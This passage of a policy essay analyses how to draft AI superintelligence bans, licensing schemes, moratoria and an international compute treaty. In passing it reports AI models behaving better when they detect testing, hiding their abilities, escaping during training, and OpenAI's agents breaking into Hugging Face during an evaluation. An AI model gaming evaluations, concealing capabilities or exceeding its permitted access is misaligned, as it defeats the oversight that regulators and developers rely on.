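As a fallback, the Alliance argued that if cloned embryos were embryos, cloning was perhaps illegal even with a license, because the 1990 Act prohibited outright the replacement of "a nucleus of a cell of an embryo". The Lords rejected this too, because cloners replace the nucleus of an egg, and an egg is not an embryo. The judges therefore read the licensing rule generously but the absolute prohibition literally. A drafter of a ban should expect the literal reading, particularly if breaking the ban is a crime.

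Parliament's 1990 definition of an embryo mistakenly described how scientists made it instead of what it was. An AI statute would make the same mistake if it defined superintelligence as "a model" that a developer has "trained", because the dangerous system might be a group of ordinary models working together. About 1,200 agents exchanged messages during the Hugging Face episode. In 2008, Parliament rewrote the embryo definition to include an egg undergoing "any other process capable of resulting in an embryo". An AI drafter could similarly cover "any system or group of systems, however produced".

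Waiting for judges to repair the definition is risky even in Britain, where a final answer took 16 months. British judges would probably take the same approach to the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI drafted and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced. However, Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* cautions that such bills rarely become law. American courts are less willing to repair definitions, as the ruling on the Rio music player showed.

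### Repairs open to a drafter

A statute could define superintelligence as a system that exceeds a given score on named tests. Companies would know what the law required, and a prosecutor would need only the test results to show that a system met the definition.

But tests go out of date faster than statutes. The best score on FrontierMath's hardest tier was about 5% in July 2025, 14 months before Astra's near-perfect result. Between those dates, Epoch AI, which runs FrontierMath, corrected errors in 42% of the benchmark's problems. A law that named the original version would have kept the errors. Companies normally train their models to do well on tests, but a ban would give them a reason to train for low scores, because a high score would make the product illegal.

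The ban could depend on an **expert determination**, applying once a panel of scientists finds that a system meets a general definition. The Act already provides for an advisory board of AI experts, which could do this work. A panel can weigh test results, notice when they seem to understate a model's abilities, and take new designs into account, none of which a fixed list can do. A company that received a determination would also know whether the ban applied to its system.

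Until then, however, the panel would be guessing, and by the time it decided, the system would exist. The law would have to require developers to submit unfinished models during training. The panel would also need experts who understand these systems and have no stake in the companies that build them, and there may not be many.

The law could create a rebuttable presumption that a system is superintelligent if it exceeds some measurable level, and let the developer prove otherwise. It makes sense for the developer to produce the evidence because it has the model, the records and the engineers. The EU uses this method for the most powerful models.

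The presumption burdens developers of harmless systems, who would have to prove that an ability is absent. As the arithmetic above shows, that can take thousands of trials for a single ability, and a model that hides what it can do would make even those results doubtful. A presumption also works better for an order to stop than for a prison sentence, because an American prosecutor must prove every element of a crime and can't make the defendant disprove one.

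**Banning an activity.** Britain's emergency act of 2001 didn't ask what a cloned embryo might become. It prohibited one physical act, and a doctor would know whether he was about to commit it. If the worry is recursive self-improvement, an AI statute could do something similar:

"A person may not allow an AI system to change the training code, training data or parameters of a frontier model unless a named employee has reviewed and approved the change."

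An inspector could check compliance with this clause from a company's logs without measuring a system's intelligence, and the duty would apply before a dangerous system existed. The clause would slow a lot of harmless work, since developers already let software choose training data and adjust settings. Some companies would have an employee approve 400 changes a day without reading them. The clause would also let engineers build a superintelligence if they made every change by hand.

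## Writing a licensing scheme

A licensing law can use a rougher definition than a permanent ban can, because an agency judges each model. But the drafter has to decide how the agency judges, how long it may take, and what a company may do while it waits.

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, wrote two model bills of this kind as templates for members of Congress to borrow from. It published the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act in April 2024 and a heavily revised version, the Responsible AI Act, in April 2025. Its *Model Legislation* (2025) describes the later bill as ambitious by the standards of Congress but close to the minimum needed to protect humanity.

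The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz went through the 2024 text clause by clause in *RTFB*. He supported most of its aims but thought it didn't make clear what companies had to do to get a license.

### Which acts need a license

The core of a licensing law is one sentence, such as "A person may not train a frontier model without a license granted under this Act." A drafter could replace "train" with several other verbs.

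Requiring a license to own a large cluster of AI chips regulates AI development at the earliest stage, and an inspector can find a building full of chips more easily than a training run. But the requirement also covers a cloud company that never trains a model, and the agency learns little about the models inside a building by licensing it.

Requiring a license to "train" a model lets the agency stop a dangerous one before anyone can steal it or run it. But the applicant has no model to test yet, so the agency has to judge a plan.

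The word "use" would cover a company running a model internally, including in an evaluation like the one in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The clause would need an exception for tests that the license application requires, because otherwise nobody could legally gather the evidence to apply.

"Release" gives the agency the most evidence, but it leaves theft and internal accidents uncovered.

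The 2024 bill required separate permits for hardware, training, possession of a model's weights (its parameters) and deployment. Zvi thought the division made sense because each step has its own risks, but he worried about how many applications ordinary business would require. A deployment permit covered one final version of a model for one set of users, and a company had to apply again if it substantially changed the model or the set of users. The bill had no separate category for internal use. Employees might count as a set of users, but a drafter who cares about internal use should name it.

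Requiring several licenses in a row also creates a financial risk. A company could spend a billion dollars on licensed training and then be denied a license to release the model. Builders of American nuclear reactors once faced the same risk, because they needed one permission to build and another to operate. In 1989 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission introduced a combined license, which specifies in advance the inspections and tests the finished reactor must pass. An AI statute could similarly attach a list of tests to the training license and guarantee a release license for any model that passed. The agency would need the power to add tests later, in case training produced a dangerous ability that nobody had thought to test for.

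### Tiers of concern

The 2024 bill sorted AI systems into four tiers, and only the upper two needed licenses.

| Tier | Which systems | What the developer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Low concern | At first, a final training run below 10^24 operations | Nothing |
| Medium concern | At first, 10^24 operations or more, unless a higher tier applies | Register the training plan, test every month, and stop training if the model reaches 80% on any listed benchmark |
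| High concern | At least one capability that could pose major security risks, or capabilities at or very near the frontier | Get licenses |
| Extremely high concern | The agency defines these within 12 months | Meet deployment requirements that the agency writes within 30 months |

The bill used compute to separate only the bottom two tiers. A medium-concern model moved up when it scored 80% on one of the benchmarks, even during training. This rule would catch a small model that was unexpectedly capable, but it would also give developers a strong reason to keep scores below 80%. The bill made deliberately sabotaging a benchmark a misdemeanor. Zvi thought it should be a felony because it amounts to lying on an application.

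He also considered 10^24 operations too low. That is a hundredth of the threshold in current American state laws. The bill required the agency's head, the Administrator, to review the high-concern thresholds every year and fix any that were inadequate, but it didn't tell the Administrator to remove any that had become unnecessary.

For the top tier, the agency had to consider whether the developer had a mathematical proof that its system was "robustly aligned", meaning roughly that it would reliably do what its operators intended. The agency also had to consider whether the system was "inherently unable" to help with weapons of mass destruction or to copy itself. Zvi doubted that any system powerful enough for this tier could meet those tests soon. The top tier would therefore have worked as a moratorium until someone found a proof.

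### The application and the test for granting it

Under the 2024 bill, an application to train a model would describe its maximum intended capabilities, a compute budget and schedule, and protections against the model escaping during training. It would also contain a theory predicting how the model's capabilities would develop, and a plan for responding if the predictions failed, which could include halting the run and telling the government.

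The forecasting requirement may be the most useful idea in the bill. A company that badly mispredicts its model's abilities doesn't understand what it is building, and an agency can discover this without first agreeing with the company on which abilities are dangerous.

Developers of specialized systems could use a form of less than two pages. The bill's examples included self-driving cars, fraud detection, weather forecasting and image generators. Zvi objected that eligibility for the short form should depend on what a system can do, whatever its developer says it is for. He quotes another reader of the bill, Jules Robins, who gave the example of a model trained to predict supply and demand, which might learn a great deal about the rest of the world to do so well.

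The drafter must next choose between "the agency shall grant a license if" and "the agency may grant a license if". With "shall", every company that meets the listed conditions gets a license, which makes favoritism harder and lets companies plan. With "may", the agency can refuse a company that has met each condition on paper while evading its purpose. Zvi found neither option fully satisfactory. A fixed list has to be strict enough to stop a developer that is actively trying to get around it, which burdens everyone else. Discretion avoids that burden but lets officials favor particular companies.

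The bill left much to the agency's discretion. The agency would score each application against criteria it had yet to write, and one factor was the applicant's reputation. Zvi warned that an administration could use this factor to deny Elon Musk a license or keep out newcomers.

A total score can also hide a fatal weakness. Suppose there are ten criteria worth ten points each, and a license requires 80 points. A developer with full marks on nine criteria but no way to shut its model down scores 90 and gets the license. A minimum score for each criterion would prevent this.

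Open-weight models would do badly under almost any scoring system, because their developers can't trace the copies, shut them down or keep the safeguards in place. Zvi counted eight deployment criteria in the bill and thought an open-weight model would fail five of them. The bill nevertheless told the agency to weigh the benefits of open development and make "no automatic determinations". That left the agency to decide whether developers could release the weights of high-concern models, one of the most disputed questions in AI policy. If Congress wants to forbid such releases or exempt them, it should say so in the statute.

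A statute should also set a standard of proof, which is how sure the agency must be before it grants a license. The bill's scoring system put off that question too, but the bill did set a standard for courts. If the agency made a definition or criterion stricter, a judge could overturn the change only on "clear and convincing evidence" either that overturning it would not pose major security risks or that the agency had exceeded its authority. This standard is higher than in most civil cases, where a party only has to show that its claim is more likely true than not. Critics also noticed that the agency could tighten its rules almost at will but had to make formal findings before relaxing them.

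### What drug makers and reactor builders can prove

Trump administration officials considered licensing frontier models the way the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) licenses drugs, according to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026). The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act is a "shall" statute, meaning that the FDA must approve a new drug unless one of the grounds for refusal listed in the Act applies. One ground is a lack of "substantial evidence" that the drug works. The Act defines substantial evidence as evidence from "adequate and well-controlled investigations", which usually compare patients who take the drug with patients who take a placebo or an existing treatment.

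Those trials are informative because the pill sold in the pharmacy is the same as the pill tested in the trial. An AI developer, by contrast, keeps changing its model's instructions and tools after testing. Some models may also detect that they are being tested and behave better during the test.

Drug trials can miss rare harms. If a side effect affects one patient in 10,000, there is a 74% chance that no one in a trial of 3,000 patients will have it. The FDA can tolerate this because it collects reports after the drug goes on sale and can then withdraw it, but if people lose control of an AI system, the first report might come too late.

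The wording of the test for a nuclear reactor is much vaguer. The Atomic Energy Act requires "adequate protection to the health and safety of the public", and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules have long required "reasonable assurance" that a reactor will not endanger people. The Commission backed those phrases with engineering limits. For decades, an applicant had to calculate what would happen if a reactor lost its cooling water and show that the metal tubes around the fuel would stay below 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit. Engineers could check the calculation against laboratory experiments without having to damage a reactor.

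Nobody knows of a comparable number for AI, and no developer can calculate from its training data how close a model is to deceiving its operators. If a drafter copied "reasonable assurance" into an AI statute, courts would lack the engineering that gives the phrase its meaning in nuclear law. For now, an AI licensing test would have to rest on narrower evidence, such as whether a controlled trial shows that a model helps novices develop a biological weapon, and on things an inspector can see, such as the security around the model's weights.

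### When the agency runs out of time

Under the 2024 bill, three human officials, called "AI Judges" and chosen at random, would decide each application within 60 days, with help from private technical evaluators. Zvi thought random panels would make outcomes unpredictable, and he was uneasy that the bill openly provided for cases where the agency lacked the capacity to meet the deadline.

That fear was reasonable. By one estimate, about 81 models trained with more than 10^26 operations will have been released by the end of 2028. If each needed a license for training, for possession of the weights and for deployment, companies would file about 243 applications, or about 120 a year over two years. A panel that hears one case at a time and takes the full 60 days can decide six a year, so the agency would need 20 panels of three judges, not counting applications for updated models. Zvi asked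 someone with experience of political campaigns to read the bill, and that person thought it was a serious mistake to create a new agency when an existing one could take on the work sooner.

If the agency misses its deadline, the statute can treat its silence as refusal or as approval. Congress has used both rules for new drugs. Under the 1938 Act, a company could start selling a new drug 60 days after it applied unless the FDA objected. In September 1960 the FDA received an application for thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA medical officer who reviewed it, found the safety evidence inadequate and kept asking for more, and each resubmission restarted the 60 days. The company withdrew its application in March 1962, after doctors had linked the drug to severe birth defects in thousands of babies abroad. Congress changed the rule that year, and since then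 companies have had to wait for approval.

Kelsey succeeded because she was stubborn and the law let her restart the review period. If an AI statute treats an agency's silence as approval, the agency needs at least that power, with some limit on how often it can use it.

Congress kept the lighter default for the earlier stage of testing a new drug on people, which a company can begin 30 days after it notifies the FDA unless the agency orders a hold. An AI law could similarly let a developer begin a small internal test after 30 days unless the regulator objects, but require an explicit decision before release. If the bill's sponsor mainly fears that a model will escape during training, the stricter rule should apply to the earlier stage instead.

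### Conditions, changes and suspension

A license can come with conditions. The 2024 bill let the agency require outside audits, penetration testing (hiring people to try to break in), limits on compute, watermarks and liability insurance. If the agency listed a precaution but did not require it, it had to explain why. Conditions are useful when the agency is unsure about a model, since it can license the model for a few hundred researchers before it allows a general release. But they also make it easier for the agency to approve a model it should refuse.

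Developers change models constantly, so drafters have to specify which changes need approval. Under the 2024 bill, a developer would have needed a new training license to add "features" that the original license did not include. Zvi asked Google's Gemini model to interpret that word. Under its reading, "features" might have covered a new button for clearing the chat history but not an improvement in the model's efficiency, which matters more for safety.

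The FDA sorts changes to a drug by their likely effect. A manufacturer needs approval before it makes a major change, has to notify the agency of a moderate one, and can put a minor one in its annual report. Reactor operators have traditionally been able to modify a plant without asking unless the change met one of a list of criteria, such as causing more than a minimal increase in the likelihood of an accident.

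An AI statute could require the developer to rerun the licensing tests after every change and to apply again if any dangerous ability had risen by a stated amount. New tools, greater autonomy or a much larger group of users could also trigger a new application. The developer would do most of this checking itself, so the agency would need access to the results.

**Suspension** has to work faster than the rest of the scheme. In drug law, the Secretary of Health and Human Services can suspend an approval at once if a drug is an "imminent hazard to the public health", but then has to offer the company an expedited hearing. A drafter adapting this for AI also has to specify whether the order covers only new customers or also existing ones and the company's own use. Khan notes that Anthropic's June 2026 framework would let the government reverse a deployment as well as block it.

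The 2024 bill would have allowed the President to declare an AI emergency for up to a year, and only Congress could extend it. During the emergency, the government could suspend licenses, seize model weights, restrict access to hardware and impose a general moratorium. It could also take any other action consistent with the statute that the Administrator considered necessary against an imminent major security risk.

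Zvi disliked emergency powers but could think of no alternative if a system had to be stopped within days. Jason Green-Lowe, the Center's executive director, argued for writing the powers down beforehand, because officials without a plan might nationalize the whole industry over a marginal threat or hesitate while a rogue system spread. This is a good argument for listing specific powers, but not for the open-ended power at the end of the list.

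### Appeals, fees and the cost of not applying

A company that lost before a panel could go to a fixed appeals board, which could reconsider the whole case, and then to court. Zvi thought this was backwards. Criminal law gives defendants extra chances because convicting an innocent person is the worse mistake, but in this scheme the worse mistake is licensing a dangerous model. If only the applicant can appeal, nobody corrects that mistake. The bill partly dealt with this because, according to Robins, it gave a second official legal standing to challenge an agency head who was not cautious enough. He worried that confidentiality rules could stop that official from acting.

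The fee clause exempted research, fast-track and open-source applications and named no amounts. The FDA charges more than $4 million for a full application, and Congress introduced those fees in 1992 so that the agency could hire more reviewers and decide faster. A frontier developer could easily afford a fee of that size, although Zvi wrote that any fee large enough to matter would be outrageous. The greater danger is that with only about five frontier developers, each would supply a large part of the licensing agency's income, which would give officials a reason to keep them happy. Funding from Congress would avoid this but leave the agency exposed to budget cuts.

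A licensing law also has to make applying more attractive than not applying. Under the 2024 bill, a developer that expected a refusal would do better not to apply. A company that trained a model after the agency refused it a license would commit a felony, and those responsible would face 10 to 25 years in prison. Someone who used or improved a frontier model without ever applying would commit a misdemeanor and face six months to a year.

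### The 2025 rewrite

Under the 2025 bill, a developer would need an independent private auditor to certify its safeguards before it could get a deployment license (Center for AI Policy, 2025). A new Frontier AI Administration would review the audit and could demand further safeguards. The bill exempted developers that spent less than $1 billion on training, as well as narrow systems with limited uses. It kept the emergency powers and added provisions for compensating innocent parties.

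The reasons were mostly political. Green-Lowe described the new version as more "Republican-friendly", with less bureaucracy and administrative law. He had found that congressional staff quickly ended the meeting when he mentioned banning or pausing superintelligence research, but invited him back when he talked about mandatory audits. His practical argument was that outside evaluators often get only a rushed look at an early version of a model, because the company doesn't have to give them access. If the company needed their approval to deploy, they could insist on better access.

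The rewrite removed some protection, though. The Center's summary mentions a license only for deployment, so a company might train a dangerous model and use it internally without one. The bill's security rules for large data centers would reduce the risk of theft, but the agency would not learn from them what the model could do. An auditor paid by the developer also has a reason to be lenient. Bullock expects auditors under Illinois's law to compete to cause their customers the least trouble. The government review in the 2025 bill would partly address this problem if the agency had enough experts to catch a bad audit.

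Another objection was that the bill read like an agency regulation. One critic pointed to its definition of a frontier model, which in places used 10^26 operations. Because Congress rarely repeals statutes, the critic wanted the bill to define the term broadly and let an agency set the numbers.

The Center replied that the Administrator could "update or modify any of the technical thresholds" by regulation, and that the bill created a deputy whose main task was to keep the standards current. The critic answered that the methods of regulation could go out of date as well as the thresholds. The Center seems right about the thresholds, but the critic's point about methods still holds, because the power to change a threshold doesn't let an agency turn a deployment license into a training license if the danger moves to an earlier stage.

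The 2024 version of the bill gave the agency too much flexibility. Congress can reject an agency's rule, and the agency then may not reissue it in "substantially the same" form. Under the bill, changing one threshold or consequence by 20% was enough to make it a different rule. If Congress had rejected a threshold of 10^25 operations, the agency could have issued one of 8 × 10^24, which is stricter. Zvi wanted this clause removed. Another reader estimated that the bill contained at least 50 provisions with no precedent in federal law, and argued that so many would give the statute too many ways to fail.

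### The Fable 5 order

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick issued the order against Fable 5 in a letter sent to Anthropic on June 12, 2026. The letter required a license before any export or transfer of the company's Mythos and Fable models. This included giving access to any foreign person anywhere in the world, even an Anthropic employee, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic responded by disabling Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers, including Americans, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

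The government did not publish the letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* inferred that its legal basis was most likely the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. That act lets the Commerce Department privately tell a company that it needs a license for an activity that may involve weapons of mass destruction. The department had often sent such letters to chip exporters about particular buyers in China. Applying one to every foreign national, for a product previously under no export controls, was new. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reported doubts about whether the law covers the mere use of a model.

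Accounts differed on the reason for the export controls. Anthropic said that the government was concerned about ways to bypass the models' safety controls, and that these weaknesses were minor and common to other companies' models. According to Kim (2026), in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse*, Reuters obtained the letter and reported a fear that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models. Some observers suspected that the administration was singling out Anthropic, which the Department of War had labeled a supply chain risk in February.

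The department authorized release to specific trusted partners. It then told Anthropic in a letter of June 30 that a license was "no longer required". The restrictions had lasted 18 days, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

Bullock, like Ball, saw this as licensing without a statute, a "de facto licensing regime". The order had the first clause of a licensing law, an act that nobody may perform without permission, but lacked most of the others. Ball had complained that there was no public test, and Bullock thought there was no due process either. The 2018 act also exempts most export control decisions from the usual rules on public comment and judicial review. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, contrasted the government's ad hoc evaluations with a regime whose rules companies know in advance, where completing a set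 checklist lets them distribute a model. Cato's Will Duffield had called the 2024 model bill an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint".

EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026) quotes a statement in which Anthropic did not object to the power itself, but wanted the government to use it through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Bullock took no position on whether the order was justified. He objected that the government had to improvise with a power designed for something else.

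At least one bill would leave that problem in place. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* describes a proposal that would put frontier models through a mandatory government checkpoint "without a formal licensing regime". After testing a model, the director of the National Security Agency would share guidance with the developer, which could then decide what to do. If the tests found something alarming and the developer released the model anyway, the government would have to find the power to stop it in another law, perhaps the same export control act.

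## Writing a moratorium or a ban

A moratorium, unlike a licensing law, forbids a whole class of work without a review of each model, so its drafters have to settle almost everything in advance. They have to specify what must stop, what may continue, what happens to half-finished work, which event ends the prohibition, and who decides that the event has happened. A permanent ban needs the same clauses except the last two.

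### The gain-of-function pause, 2014 to 2017

In October 2014, after a series of accidents at federal laboratories, the White House paused new federal funding for certain virus experiments, which virologists call gain-of-function research. The pause covered projects that could be "reasonably" anticipated to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, or more contagious through the air, in mammals. Critics feared that a laboratory leak would start a pandemic, while supporters hoped the research would help identify dangerous wild viruses before they spread.

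The announcement dealt with most of the questions that an AI moratorium raises. Scientists could keep testing wild viruses unless they expected the tests to make the viruses more dangerous. The government stopped only new funding, and asked scientists who already had grants to pause voluntarily. The head of a funding agency could exempt work that was urgently necessary for public health or national security. The pause affected about 20 projects at first, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) later let roughly half resume.

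The pause was hard to apply when NIH had to predict an experiment's result. In 2016 NIH decided that the pause did not cover an American grantee's plan to combine parts of bat coronaviruses at a laboratory in Wuhan, but it told the grantee to stop and report if a new virus grew more than ten times as well as the original. NIH later accused the grantee of failing to report such a result promptly, which the grantee denied. An AI law that let training continue until a model showed a dangerous ability would depend on the developer's honesty in the same way.

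The pause was to last until the government adopted a policy for reviewing these experiments. An advisory board made its recommendations in May 2016, and the White House issued guidance in January 2017. NIH lifted the pause on December 19, 2017, after 38 months, when its parent department adopted a review procedure. The exit condition required a procedure but no finding that the experiments were safe, and scientists still disagreed about their safety when funding resumed. In May 2025 President Trump ordered another suspension, also to last until a new policy was ready.

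The government can pause its funding quickly because it only has to stop paying. A pause would have little effect on frontier AI companies, which mostly spend private money.

### Stopping the buildings

The Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act would stop construction. Senator Sanders introduced it as S. 4214 on March 25, 2026, and it went to the Senate Commerce Committee. A tracking site showed no further action by June 9, and the bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

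A site counts as an "artificial intelligence data center" if it is "used for the development or operation of artificial intelligence models at scale". It also counts if its power capacity is above 20 megawatts and it either has liquid cooling or can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack.

The use test has no numerical threshold, so "at scale" could mean a hundred chips or a hundred thousand. It also covers only sites already in use, so the government would mostly have to rely on the power test to stop new construction. A company could argue that it may build a new 19-megawatt site because the site would become an AI data center only after it opened.

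A 19-megawatt site could run about 13,500 chips if each chip, with its share of the servers and cooling, needs about 1.4 kilowatts. If each chip has a top speed of 10^15 operations per second and runs at 40% of it, together they would reach 10^26 operations, the threshold in the state laws, in about seven months. A company could also build several sites. The bill combines "contiguous, adjacent, or otherwise connected sites" under common ownership, but it is unclear whether "otherwise connected" includes two buildings 50 miles apart that share a fiber-optic cable. A drafter who wants a data link to count as a connection should say so in the bill.

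The power test doesn't mention AI, so a liquid-cooled cryptocurrency mine could meet it. A government supercomputer that simulates nuclear weapons could too, since the bill has no exception for science or defense.

Under the bill, construction and upgrading "may not commence or proceed". The word "proceed" covers work under way, so builders would have to stop on the day of enactment, even if the building had no roof, and couldn't make the site safe first. The bill doesn't define "upgrading". Replacing a broken chip with an identical one is presumably a repair, but the manufacturer may by then sell only a faster chip, and installing that could count as an upgrade. So could installing better equipment to protect a model from thieves.

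Existing data centers would keep running, and the bill doesn't limit what their owners train or release. A company could move chips from serving customers to training, and better algorithms would let it get more from the same chips. S. 4214 would therefore limit the growth of computing power in the United States. That would probably slow AI development but not stop anyone from building a dangerous model that today's data centers can train. The government wouldn't necessarily learn about such a model either. The Secretary of Energy's quarterly reports would cover 11 subjects, including noise, wages and cooling chemicals, but not how many chips a site has or what its owner trains on them.

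The moratorium would end only after Congress passed one or more further laws. Together, these laws would have to "ensure" federal approval of AI products before release, policies against job displacement, a public share of AI companies' wealth, and five conditions for new data centers. For example, a new data center could not raise consumers' electricity bills, and local communities would have to be able to refuse it. One of the laws would also have to expressly end the moratorium.

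Some of these conditions reflect local complaints more than fear of superintelligence. Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, cites a count of roughly 45 local ballot measures on data centers in November 2026. About 33 restrictive measures passed, mainly because of utility bills, noise and strain on infrastructure. S. 4214 would keep the AI industry paused if it raised electricity prices, even if it were perfectly safe.

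A later Congress could end the moratorium in a single sentence without meeting any of the conditions, because one Congress can't prevent another from repealing a statute. Requiring an express termination would still stop a company from arguing in court that a later AI law had satisfied the conditions and ended the moratorium by implication.

**The export clause** would take effect on enactment. The Secretary of Commerce would have to block exports of computing hardware for AI data centers, or for training or running AI models at scale, to any country without laws "comparable" to the ones on Congress's list. The United States doesn't have those laws itself. Hardly any country could qualify, so the clause would cut off Britain and Japan along with China.

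The sponsor's summary, *Section by Section*, describes this clause as a ban on exporting US-origin "advanced AI chips and computing hardware". But the bill covers any product containing an integrated circuit, even a cheap network switch, if the buyer wants it for one of the listed uses. The clause also has no termination provision of its own. Because the export ban is in a different section, it would stay in force even if Congress terminated "the moratorium under this subsection" and let American data centers grow again.

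### Stopping the training

The House version of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, H.R. 10538, would impose a pause during which nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system or deploy an unreleased one, The Standard reports. Systems already on sale would stay available, and Casar said "No one is coming to take away your ChatGPT," according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*.

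A pause that leaves a model on sale but forbids anyone to change it is risky. Suppose a company discovers that its released model gives useful advice on making a virus more contagious. The company would usually fine-tune the model until it refuses, but the pause would forbid that. Sanders and Casar want the new Department of Artificial Intelligence to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, but the pause begins before that department exists. The bill needs an exception for changes that only reduce a dangerous ability, with a duty to report each change within a day or so.

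Safety researchers would need an exception too. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, a model that anyone can download, with about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, well above the bill's threshold of 10^25. A graduate student who fine-tuned a copy to study how models deceive people would violate the pause as reported. Exempting all "safety research" would let companies apply that label to their ordinary work, since almost any improvement in a model's reliability also makes it more useful. A drafter could instead exempt changes to an already released model that take fewer than 10^22 operations, provided nobody deploys the result.

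Roll Call reports that after the pause, developers would submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment. Scripps News adds that a company would need a federal charter and would have to give regulators full access to its systems, staff and facilities. The pause would lead into a licensing scheme, so the drafter would have to settle the questions that such a scheme raises, such as whether a company may start training once it has submitted its plan or has to wait for an answer.

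### If nobody staffs the department

Under the House condition, the pause would last until the department was "fully staffed" and had written its safety rules. Large agencies almost always have vacancies, so this condition, read literally, would let a single unfilled job prolong the pause. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the September 3 announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, set a looser condition, which required a regulator that was "up and running" with rules and a review process.

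The top job matters more, because the President would have to nominate a secretary, the Senate confirm that person, and Congress provide the money, and any of them could refuse. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from federal employees, had too few members to decide cases from January 2017 to March 2022, and thousands of cases piled up. If the same thing happened to the Department of Artificial Intelligence, the temporary pause would become a ban on training large models.

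A president who opposed the pause would probably staff the department quickly to end it. Trump told the United Nations in September, "We will only encourage superintelligence," Common Dreams reports. If Congress passed the Act over his veto, leaving the department empty would keep American companies paused, so he would do better to appoint a secretary quickly, hire a small staff, declare the department fully staffed and publish a few pages of weak rules. Because the exit condition depends on hiring, a president who liked the pause could prolong it by leaving posts vacant.

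The secretary would also adjust the 10^25 threshold every year. If that includes the power to raise it, the secretary could set it at 10^30 and end the pause in practice before writing any safety rules. Without a secretary, nobody could lower the threshold to keep up with better algorithms.

A drafter could repair most of this with a clause like the following:

"The pause ends 90 days after the Secretary publishes both final rules on testing, security and shutdown and a finding, supported by evidence, that the Department can review every application it expects to receive in the next year. If no Secretary is in office one year after enactment, the Director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology shall perform the Secretary's duties. During the pause, the Secretary may lower the compute threshold but may not raise it."

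A court could review the finding, and a single vacant post would no longer matter. The clause can't force a hostile administration to write good rules, but Congress could specify in the statute which subjects the rules must cover and the minimum they must require.

### Stopping the research

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a much broader halt, led by the United States and China. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose leaders expect superintelligence built with anything like current methods to cause human extinction. No government has adopted their draft, and they concede that the political will for it does not exist.

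MIRI's draft agreement would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. According to the draft, DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would allow training runs of that size, but MIRI's agreement would not.

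To check compliance, the coalition would have to know where the world's AI chips are. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, outside a monitored facility. That many cost about $500,000 in 2025. A couple of months earlier, MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares had suggested a stricter limit of eight advanced chips in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

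The 16-chip limit works well against large runs but poorly against medium ones. At 40% of top speed, 16 chips would need about five years to reach 10^24 operations but only 18 days to reach 10^22. Someone could therefore use unmonitored chips to carry out a run that requires approval.

Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips using sales records, electricity use, inspections and whistleblowers. New chips would be easier to track because few factories make them. Scher and colleagues reject voluntary registration because each government would assume the other was hiding chips. Inside the monitored facilities, inspectors would check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. At first, they would do this through continuous physical access to the chips.

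Better algorithms would undermine all of this. If the compute needed for a given ability fell by a factor of three each year, after two years those 16 chips could do in under seven months what would have taken them five years. The transformer alone, the design behind today's language models, reduced the compute needed by an estimated factor of 7.2. The draft therefore restricts research into more capable general AI, as well as research that would make violations harder to detect. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this work, so governments could interview many of them and protect whistleblowers. Researchers doing medium-sized training runs would have to use approved methods.

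The argument for restricting research is sound if the halt has to last for decades, but the restriction would be very hard to write. A drafter would have to describe a forbidden idea precisely enough for a mathematician to know it was forbidden before thinking of it. MIRI wants exceptions for specialized systems such as self-driving cars, but a method that makes those cheaper to train might also make general models cheaper to train.

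A treaty also needs withdrawal terms. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests, and North Korea used that clause in 2003. Under an AI treaty, the other members would have less time to react to a withdrawal. MIRI's proposal would keep AI chips in existence so that people could continue using current models, and a country that left with 50,000 chips could pass 10^24 operations in about 14 hours. A long notice period would help only if inspectors kept control of the chips until it ended.

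### Exit conditions

The findings in S. 4214 quote two more proposals for ending a pause. A 2023 open letter wanted one of "at least 6 months". A later statement by technology leaders wanted to prohibit superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build it safely, along with "strong public buy-in". Each kind of exit condition can fail in two ways:

| Exit condition | Example | How it can end too early | How it can last forever |
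|---|---|---|---|
| Date | The 2023 open letter | Time runs out before anyone solves the problem | Legislators keep renewing it |
| Act of Congress | S. 4214 | A new majority repeals it without passing safeguards | Congress is deadlocked |
| Agency finding | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | The agency writes weak rules | Nobody staffs or funds the agency |
| Scientific consensus | MIRI's draft agreement | Officials choose scientists who agree with them | A few respected scientists keep objecting |
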